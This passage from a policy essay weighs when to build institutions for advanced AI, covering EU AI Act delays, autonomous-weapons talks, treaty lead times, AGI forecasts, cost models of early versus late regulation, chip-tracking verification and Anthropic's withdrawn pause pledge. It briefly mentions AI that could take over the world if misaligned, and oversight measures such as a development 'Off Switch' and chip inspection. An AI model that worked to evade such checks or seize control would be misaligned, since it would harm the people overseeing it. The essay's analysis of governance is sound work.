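The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, shows delays in the technical standards that the Act relies on to spell out its duties. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard. As with the Seabed Authority, politicians agreed on the principles and left the details to specialists, who have found them much harder.

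In June 2026 the EU changed the law. Parliament gave its approval on 16 June, according to a press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval on 29 June. In early December 2026 the position is as follows:

- Bans on the most harmful uses have applied since February 2025. New ones took effect on 2 December 2026. As ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains, the amendment extends the restrictions to sexual deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated images of child abuse.
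- The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.
- Rules for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring will apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028, a year late.

The law has held in part. The EU kept its structure and added prohibitions, but postponed the duties that would cost companies most. The reasons included missing standards and worries about European competitiveness, but it is hard to say how much each mattered. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the original law was too demanding on high-risk systems and that the changes were mostly cosmetic, so that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

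### Thirteen years of talks about autonomous weapons

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which were then mostly hypothetical. By 2026, when the parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, drones that can steer themselves to a target had become common on the battlefield in Ukraine.

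Support for rules on autonomous weapons was broad. In October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The chair proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028. But all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have to agree, and they could not settle on a mandate for a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. The talks ended early on 21 November after an all-night session, according to *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

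The parties did agree to start drafting. According to Bot Mutiny, the mandate they adopted requires countries to work out an instrument by consensus, and that instrument may not be legally binding. Thirteen years after the talks began, any one of the 128 parties can still block a text, even a non-binding one.

Blinding lasers are a useful comparison because the same convention banned them in 1995 under the same consensus rule. Relations between the great powers were better then, which must have helped. But the ban also took very little away from armies, whereas an army without autonomous drones might be defeated.

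### Lead times and results

| Case | What people foresaw | How far off it was | What they agreed | Did it hold? | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Nuclear arms race | 3 years | Nothing | No agreement to test | Never took effect |
| Antarctic Treaty | Bases and fights over claims | Bases possible at once | No bases, weapons tests or new claims | Yes, with a mining ban added | 13 years (1948–1961) |
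| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit, claims to the Moon | Weapons possible at once | Bans on both | Apparently, but mining rights are in dispute | 7 years (1960–1967) |
| Moon Agreement | Mining on the Moon | Decades, and still not here | A promise to make rules later | Main space powers never joined | 14 years (1970–1984) |
| Seabed regime | Mining within years | Not here 56 years after the 1970 test | An authority to license mining and share proceeds | Rewritten in 1994, and the US is preparing to bypass it | 27 years (1967–1994), with mining rules unfinished after 59 |
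| Blinding lasers | Weapons that blind soldiers | Prototypes existed | Ban on use and transfer | Yes | 12 years (1986–1998) |
| Montreal Protocol | Loss of ozone | Already visible | Cuts in CFCs | Yes, and tightened repeatedly | 8 years (1981–1989) |
| EU AI Act | Harmful uses of AI, but not chatbots | Some uses present, chatbots 19 months away | Duties that rise with risk | Partly, with the costliest duties postponed | Almost 4 years to the first bans, 7 to full effect (2021–2028) |
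| Autonomous weapons | Machines that choose targets | A few years | To draft a text that may not bind anyone | Nothing to test yet | 13 years so far |

The five treaties that governments completed ahead of a problem took 7 to 27 years, with a median of 13. Drafting often took little of that time. The Antarctic negotiators needed nineteen months, and the Outer Space Treaty was ready for signature about seven months after the superpowers submitted their drafts. Governments spent most of the other years deciding whether they wanted an agreement, so AI that drafts treaties quickly would save less time than one might hope. The Law of the Sea conference was an exception. Its negotiators bargained for nine years, but they were dividing up expected wealth and settling much else about the sea.

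### Where early rules held

Early bans held mainly where breaking them would have gained little. That makes it hard to know how much they achieved, since countries might have kept nuclear weapons out of Antarctica and Earth orbit anyway. The best evidence that the treaties had an effect comes from Antarctica's territorial disputes and the Pentagon's laser programme. Argentina and Britain were actively disputing territory, and Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty meant that building more bases would not help either side win. The Pentagon was close to buying its laser when it dropped the programme. A ban adopted before an industry exists also avoids lobbying from that industry.

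Rules for sharing wealth did worse than prohibitions. Countries could ban military bases in Antarctica without making economic forecasts, but drafting Part XI required knowing roughly when seabed mining would start, what it would earn and how much the winners would tolerate giving away. On this evidence, a rule against copying oneself to collect more state benefits has better prospects than a permanent division of the wealth from advanced AI. The copying rule is simple, and nobody yet makes a living by breaking it. A division of wealth would resemble Part XI on a much larger scale.

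An early institution can survive for a long time and still lack power over the country that matters most. One doubt about building early was whether an institution with little to do would survive. The Seabed Authority has lasted three decades and has more than 170 members. In 2026 its members even elected Italy to a council seat on the understanding that Italy would give it up if the United States joined. But the most determined would-be miner is working through the United States, the one major power that has stayed out.

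### How far the pattern can be trusted

These are the cases people remember, so they over-represent treaties that exist and still matter. Some older, less celebrated attempts went badly. In 1899, four years before the Wright brothers flew, governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. Germany, France and Russia stayed out when the ban was renewed in 1907, and airships and aeroplanes were bombing cities soon after war broke out in 1914. The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. At Ypres in 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders instead, and German officials argued that the wording did not cover it.

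The Hague bans fit the idea that early prohibitions last only while nobody has much reason to break them, and count against the more hopeful idea that a ban gains strength simply by coming first. The success rate also depends heavily on which cases are counted. Antarctica, nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers give three successes out of three, but adding the two Hague bans makes it three out of five. Even three out of three would be weak evidence, because if each ban had only an even chance of holding, all three would still hold one time in eight. The cases are also not independent, since the negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty.

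AI differs from most of these technologies because companies and armies already gain from it, so it is more like seabed mining today, or autonomous weapons, than Antarctica in 1959. But some of the dangers discussed here have not arrived yet, and no industry yet profits from minds that can be copied and given a vote.

AI also moves much faster. The seabed negotiators could be wrong by half a century about when mining would begin and still have time to correct the treaty. Nineteen months after the AI Act was proposed, a product appeared that did not fit its categories. Speed would help in one respect, because an institution for AI might have to survive only a few idle years instead of several decades. But at the median lead time of 13 years, a treaty first proposed in the month ChatGPT appeared would take effect in late 2035.

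## How much time is there, and how can early and late building be weighed?

A treaty proposed today would take effect in late 2039 if it took 13 years, the median in the cases above. Forecasters disagree so widely about when advanced AI will arrive that this could be ten years before anyone needs the treaty or ten years after. Anyone deciding whether to build an institution now has to allow for that whole range.

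### When might advanced AI arrive?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panels of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

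Together, the two answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The panels may have underestimated near-term progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The evaluation group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

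Other forecasters expect advanced AI sooner, and their estimates have shifted in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks people who publish their estimates. Nearly all of those who revised them in 2025 moved to later dates, and everyone who revised them between January and April 2026 moved to earlier ones. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model had since moved their dates slightly earlier again.

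In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that informed people have disagreed for so long about when advanced AI will arrive that everyone should take a wide range of dates seriously. He thinks arguing over whose date is right is mostly a distraction. Many forecasters already consider a wide range, although the public usually hears a single year.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Median | Spread |
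|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at almost all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Half the probability lies between 2039 and 2065 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | 2038 | 80% between 3 and 100 years away |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% between 2027 and some time after 2050 |

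Kokotajlo thinks such AI is most likely to arrive in 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then. The definitions differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. AI much less capable than AGI could also cause some coordination problems, for example if assistants reserved every restaurant table in town.

Ord argues that a minister should not pick the most convenient date in the range, just as a mayor should not ignore a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. He also argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until the events are under way, when only the bluntest responses will be left. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord kept the median of 2038 but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

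Ord also defends slow projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. On the same forecast, a treaty that takes 13 years to complete would have a less than even chance of being ready in time. If AI does take that long, the leaders, companies and technologies that matter may have changed, so a treaty written around today's leading AI companies might not fit.

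### How close is brain emulation?

Emulation looks much further away. Researchers mapped the 302 neurons of a roundworm in 1986, but nearly forty years later no simulation reproduced all its behaviour. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the diagram to simulate the brain and predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming. Experiments confirmed most of the predictions, but the simulation treated all neurons as alike and could not learn.

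In April 2025 another consortium, MICrONS, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, put the cost of mapping at about $16,500 per neuron for the roundworm and about $100 per neuron for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The resulting map would not be a working mind, because a wiring diagram leaves out much of how each cell behaves.

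Advanced AI could greatly shorten the time to human emulation. Software already does most of the tracing, but people still spent about 33 working years correcting its mistakes in the fly brain. Suppose human emulation is 60 years away at today's pace, and in 2038 AI starts to speed up research tenfold. Researchers would have done 12 years of the work by then and would finish the remaining 48 in about five, so emulation would arrive around 2043 instead of 2086. Slicing and scanning tissue would probably speed up less than the analysis, so emulation might arrive later than 2043.

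A government that planned to start on emulation rules after dealing with AI would therefore have only about five years to prepare them. It would do better to write rules on copying that apply to any software mind and have them ready when advanced AI arrives. Those rules would be useful even if nobody emulated a human brain.

### A model of building early or late

Suppose a government can set up an inspectorate for data centres now, or wait until somebody is caught hiding a large number of AI agents in one. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate what the choice depends on.

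| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the problem arrives | 0.3 |
| L | Loss if nobody controls it | $100 billion |
| e | Chance that an early inspectorate prevents the loss | 0.3 |
| l | Chance that a late one does | 0.2 |
| c | Cost of building it | $2 billion |
| H | Expected harm from a bad early design | 0 |

Building early costs c whether or not the problem arrives, so its expected value is peL − c − H. A government that waits pays only if the problem arrives, and gets p(lL − c). Early building therefore beats late building by

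pL(e − l) − c(1 − p) − H.

The first term is the value of better odds, and the second is the expected waste from building for a problem that may never come. In the example, these are $3 billion and $1.4 billion, so building early is better by $1.6 billion. If late builders would do just as well, with l also at 0.3, building early is worse by $1.4 billion.

Late builders might do as well as early ones because they can see the problem. They may also have tools that apply after harm occurs. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that such tools, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios, and that the best approach depends on how large the harm could be relative to the technology's benefits.

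A third choice is to prepare now and build later. Suppose the government spends $1 billion on training inspectors and testing methods, and this raises a late inspectorate's chance of success from 20% to 35%.

| Plan | Chance of preventing the loss if the problem arrives | Expected gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then build | 20% | $5.4 billion |
| Build now | 30% | $7.0 billion |
| Prepare now, build if needed | 35% | $8.9 billion |

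Preparing is worth $3.5 billion more than waiting without preparing. It would still be worth the money if it raised the chance of success by only 3.4 percentage points, but it would have to raise that chance to about 29% to be better than building now.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends this kind of preparation for AI. It says governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build up the staff, information and legal authority to regulate well later. Its example of premature regulation is a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. It also argues that governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because transformative AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution. High stakes raise the value of preparation in the model too. If L were $10 trillion, raising the chance of success by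 one percentage point would be worth $30 billion. But the spending has to achieve that increase. Training officials can improve a domestic rule, but a treaty may still fail because a rival government refuses to sign.

### What would change the answer

Each row of the next table changes one number in the example until building now and waiting come out equal.

| Number | In the example | Building now wins if it is |
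|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem arrives (p) | 30% | Above 17% |
| Loss (L) | $100 billion | Above $47 billion |
| Cost (c) | $2 billion | Below $4.3 billion |
| Early advantage (e − l) | 10 points | Above 4.7 points |
| Harm from a bad early design (H) | 0 | Below $1.6 billion |

In this example, p could fall by almost half without changing the answer, while a five-point improvement in late building would nearly change it. Yet debates about whether to build early are often about p. Nobody has measured e or l for AI, and past treaties give only a rough idea of either.

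The value of e depends on when advanced AI is forecast to arrive. Suppose a treaty that takes 13 years to build has a 40% chance of working if it is ready before advanced AI, and no chance otherwise. The expert panel gives a 75% chance that AGI will come after 2039, if it comes this century, so e is 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%. On Ord's forecast the treaty is more likely than not to be late, so e falls below 20% and waiting becomes the better choice. On the same forecast, an institution that takes three years has about a 90% chance of being ready in time, so its e is 36% if it is as likely as the treaty to work once ready. Shorter forecasts therefore favour quick institutions over slow ones. The calculation may understate e for treaties, since a problem might take several years to become severe after advanced AI arrives.

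The harm term, H, is likely to be much larger for powerful institutions than for modest ones. An office that tests AI models and publishes the results can hardly do $1.6 billion of expected damage, but a world inspectorate with its own police might. If the inspectorate had even a 2% chance of turning into a tyranny that did $100 billion of damage, H would be $2 billion, which would outweigh the advantage of building early. A permanent tyranny would do far more damage. Late institutions can be dangerous too, particularly if a frightened government designs them in a crisis, so H should count only the extra danger from building early.

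### When there is a second chance

So far each plan has had one attempt. In practice, a government whose early inspectorate fails might build another when the problem arrives. If the second attempt still has a 20% chance, independent of the first, the chance that one of them works is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44%.

Building early is worth about $10.8 billion after subtracting the cost of the second attempt where it is needed, twice as much as waiting. Building early is now the better choice even if late builders would do just as well. With l at 30%, it is worth about $4.5 billion more than waiting, whereas before it was worth $1.4 billion less.

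This depends on the first failure not harming the second attempt. A weak inspectorate might use up the political will for a better one, or its staff might resist being replaced. If the failed attempt cuts the chance of later success from 30% to below about 9%, waiting is better again. Both attempts may also fail for the same reason. A rival that refuses to admit inspectors this year may still refuse in ten years, so the second attempt would add nothing. And some failures leave no time for another try. A government can change the rules of a guaranteed income that has gone bankrupt, but it can't fix its controls on an automated army after losing power to that army in a coup.

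### Deciding again each year

Besides building an institution now or when the problem appears, a government can wait a year and decide again, knowing more. The economics of such choices goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers land that nobody can restore once it has been developed.

Suppose a dam in a wild valley is worth $100 million. The valley without the dam will turn out to be worth either $40 million or $140 million, with even odds, so its average value is $90 million. Someone who ignores the chance to learn builds the dam. But if waiting a year costs $5 million and reveals the valley's value, the owner can wait, then build if the valley is worth $40 million and leave it alone if it is worth $140 million. This plan is worth $120 million on average, or $115 million after the cost of waiting. Economists call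 the gain from delaying an irreversible commitment in order to learn "quasi-option value".

People use this argument on both sides of the debate over AI. Some see the institution as the irreversible step, like the dam, and conclude that it is better to wait, because a singleton or a powerful agency may be impossible to dismantle. Others see advanced AI as the irreversible step and conclude that it should be held back, which requires some institution able to do so. The OECD notes, in its account of cost-benefit analysis, that both the costs and the benefits of a policy can be irreversible. The aim of preserving options favors building an institution early when it is easier to undo than the harm it is meant to prevent, which is true of a reporting requirement but not of a world government.

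The dam example also assumes that the owner learns just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning" and noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed it. But some knowledge about institutions comes only from running one. A small trial that revealed whether the inspectorate's methods worked would save the full cost of building it in the 70% of cases where they didn't. That saving averages $1.4 billion, so a trial costing less would pay for itself.

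Suppose the government in the earlier example delays building the inspectorate by a year, and 4 of the 30 percentage points of risk fall in that year. If the problem arrives during the delay, the government must rely on a late inspectorate. The expected loss from this is 0.04 × $100 billion × 0.1 = $400 million. Delaying the spending might save $100 million in interest, so the delay is worthwhile only if a year of learning would raise the early inspectorate's chance of success by more than about 1.2 percentage points. If the risk in that year were only 1 point, the interest saved would equal the expected loss, and any learning would justify the delay.

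### Spreading effort over uncertain dates

Governments and researchers can also prepare for several possible arrival dates at once. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work that would help if AI came within 20 years with work that would help if it came 20 to 70 years later. Almost everyone then thought the later period was more likely. But if AI came soon, only people already working on safety could prepare for it, and few people were doing that work.

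Cotton-Barratt assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and one extra researcher is worth ten times as much in the smaller group. The value of extra work on the soon case, relative to the later case, is the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt took the median of a few estimates from colleagues for each:

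- The soon case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Work done now would fit the soon case 1.5 times as well, because people can see it more clearly.
- The later case would receive 10 times as much work in total.

Multiplying gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later case. In a second model, work attracts more work, so anything done today keeps growing until the solution is needed. Theuncertain timing is then weighed against how much work people have already done, and the later case had received about three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so extra work on the later case was worth about one and a half times as much. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models and concluded only weakly in favour of the soon case.

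The first ratio has changed a lot since 2015. If we spread the expert panel's probability evenly between 2039 and 2050, there is about a 41% chance that AGI arrives within 20 years, given that it arrives this century. That makes the soon case about 0.7 times as likely as the later one. With Cotton-Barratt's other estimates unchanged, the two models' results become about 10 and 2, both of which favour the soon case. Those other estimates are eleven years old, however, and many more people now work on near-term AI, which would lower both results.

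Applied to institutions, this argument supports building some now and leaving others for later. Only today's governments can set up an office that will be working in 2029, but later governments can still negotiate a treaty for 2050.

### Timing the technology instead

Most formal work on timing is about when to develop or adopt AI, and takes the institutions as given. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. The longer society goes without seeing a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is.

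In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to appear. Half the industries can't switch back after adopting the new technology, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. After 20 years without trouble, the chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen to about 8%. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries adopt first and the others follow as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while the loss from a short delay is small compared with the enormous long-run benefits.

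Left alone, firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax at the same rate for every industry slows adoption but can't change the order in which industries adopt, and the most harmful uses may be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always improve on this outcome by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until a set date. This requires a regulator with some idea of which industries are dangerous before they start to adopt, so their case for gradual adoption also supports building at least one institution early.

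The model is a poor fit for some of the problems discussed here. It requires the economy to grow more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example, so it can't be applied to an economy that doubles every month. It also counts each year without a disaster as evidence that the technology is safe. If nobody could copy a mind until year 21, we would learn very little about the effects of copying from twenty years in which no income guarantee went bankrupt. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

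Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when to launch AI far beyond human ability, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If people can expect 40 more years of life without such AI and 1,400 if they survive its launch, launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

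Waiting makes the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Let m₀ be the annual death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The best wait, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

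| Fall in risk per year of safety work | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best wait is short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because it is soon finished. Bostrom then lets the pace vary, expecting safety research to go fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study it. In many of his scenarios, the best course is to build such a system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

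The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that the calculation ignores future generations, although many people alive today care about them. He doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 95% risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he thinks the calculation's standpoint is worth working out as one part of a larger view, but does not endorse it as the whole truth. In his preface to the online version, he says that he left the analysis from the standpoint of existential risk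 for future work. The paper explicitly does not endorse any particular policy.

Even if we accept Bostrom's assumptions, we can't use his calculation to decide when to build institutions. The harm from delay in his model is the deaths of people waiting for better medicine. Setting up an inspectorate or training its staff need not delay that medicine, so those deaths count against early building only if the institution slows AI down. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong that apply to institutions and so belong in H. They include cheating, work moving to less careful countries, an enforcement system that drifts towards totalitarianism, and a temporary ban that becomes permanent.

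A late pause also has to be enforceable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats another month's pause as worthwhile if it removes more of the remaining danger than the delay adds. This rule assumes that the developer is free to stop. If several companies or countries are at similar stages of development, each will hesitate to stop alone, and someone has to be able to check that the others have stopped too. Moving quickly towards AGI leaves less time to set up those checks. A company with a clear lead could pause without them, but Bostrom notes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months.

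## What could be built now, and how could mistakes be corrected?

Nobody can yet reliably check that a rival has paused AI development. Chipmakers would have to build some of the equipment for such checks into chips before selling them, which is a good reason to start work on verification early.

### Counting chips

A finished AI model fits on a few disks, so it is easy to hide. The chips that train it are harder to hide, because the most capable models need many thousands of them and as much electricity as a town. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an AI model, describes how inspectors could use this:

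1. Each chip occasionally stores a snapshot of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps enough records of each training run to show inspectors how it produced the snapshots.
3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors could look for a forbidden run by examining a random sample of a country's registered chips. If the run uses a share f of the chips and inspectors examine n, their chance of finding at least one chip from the run is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a run on 10,000 chips out of a million, 299 checks give a 95% chance. But the computing needed for an equally capable model falls by about two-thirds each year, so inspectors would need about 900 checks for the same chance after one year and 2,700 after two, even if the country still had only a million chips.

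Inspectors can't randomly check chips they don't know about, and the later a register of chips opens, the more chips it will miss. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and a register records only new ones. A register that opened today would cover 94% of all chips in four years. One that opened in two years would cover only 75% by the same date, leaving four times as many chips untracked.

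Most of what exists so far is research. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) described six largely independent ways for states to check on one another, ranging from security features inside chips to programmes for whistleblowers. In late 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia said it had built optional software that can show roughly where its chips are. No treaty requires any of this, and no international inspectorate exists to use it.

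MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction by default, wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development if they ever decide to. It argues that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to call one. Its research agenda includes basic design questions that are still open, such as which features the system needs and which chips governments would have to monitor during a halt. MIRI rates the risk of a bad lock-in under its preferred plan as medium and the plan's other main risks as low.

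### Knowing whose agent it is

When diners' AI assistants reserve every table in town, no restaurant can see that the same person has also booked at 49 others. Inspecting chips would not help, but if every assistant had to show whom it was booking for, a reservation service could limit each person to one table an evening.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents themselves. Some would link an agent to a person or company that is responsible for it, or certify how it behaves. Others would give agents safer channels for dealing with one another. A third group would report incidents and reverse harmful actions, much as a bank reverses a fraudulent payment.

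Parts of a system for identifying AI agents exist, mainly for shopping. In October 2025, Visa published a protocol that lets shops recognise approved agents. There is no general register, and an agent can do a lot online without showing who it works for.

Email shows the harm that delay can do. The engineers who designed it in the early 1980s let senders write any return address they liked, which later helped spammers and fraudsters. Others added ways to check senders, but by then millions of mail servers were running without them. Google and Yahoo started requiring these checks from bulk senders only in 2024. Agent protocols are new enough to include such checks from the start. But they could also record too much, and a record of everything people's assistants do would be very useful to a government that wanted to monitor those people. A register of agents could hide owners' names unless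 a court ordered their release, but this protects people only as long as the courts are independent.

Identifying an agent's owner is useful mostly if somebody then has to pay for the damage. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt revised product liability rules, which treat software as a product. The EU rules compensate people for injuries and for damage to their property or data, but not for lost profits, so they would not help the restaurants. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

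Many losses will also be too small to take to court. Forethought suggests that contracts could send such disputes to a neutral AI adjudicator, with a right of appeal to a human. It recommends starting early because users will need time to build trust in the adjudicator and courts may have to recognise its decisions.

### Rules that wait for a capability

Governments or companies can agree now on a rule that takes effect only when AI can do a specified task. People who doubt AI will ever do this should find the rule easy to accept, since they expect it never to take effect.

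Anthropic's chief executive proposed something similar in November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait. The table shows how many generations of models a company could build in a year if each one helped to build the next.

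| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 4.5 |

A 75-day wait slows a company by less than a third when each generation takes half a year. If AI cut that time to a week, the same wait would, without a new law, prevent more than nine-tenths of the acceleration, partly replacing the restraint of slow technological change. A 14-day wait would have much less effect with week-long generations.

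The weak point is the word "significantly", because a developer could make many small improvements, none of them large enough to activate the trigger. Capability triggers have had one long trial, in AI companies' safety policies, where the definitions also caused problems.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to put stricter safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, such as helping to create biological weapons, and to pause development if it couldn't. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause.

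Anthropic (2026) explained that capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but this mostly did not happen. Some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company, and a report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

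Competition was the other main reason. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Many critics saw a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless and ask why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible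 Scaling Policy v3* pointed to an earlier description of such commitments, which promised delays "if needed" with no obvious exception for rivals.

The wording partly supports both sides. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge had therefore become much weaker before Anthropic withdrew it, although many people still thought it was binding.

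Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping it and using the exception. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report on overall risk every three to six months. But the company sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and outsiders review the reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund also argue that a pause would have alarmed the public far more than a report could. They add that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

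Nine months later Anthropic did slow down. Nolan reports that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that its share price rose about 7%. Johnson (2026) adds in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may extend the delay in January. In his essay, Amodei also asks for the kind of legislation that Williams and Freund had wanted the company to support.

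Anthropic says the pledge led it to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and it kept those safeguards in 2026. But it abandoned the part that might have put it behind its competitors, and did so before ever having to carry it out. Early treaties show much the same pattern, holding best where they required little sacrifice from countries. The six-week delay in November is weak evidence that a company will make larger sacrifices, since it is shorter than a lead of a few months. Anthropic is also free to decide when the delay ends.

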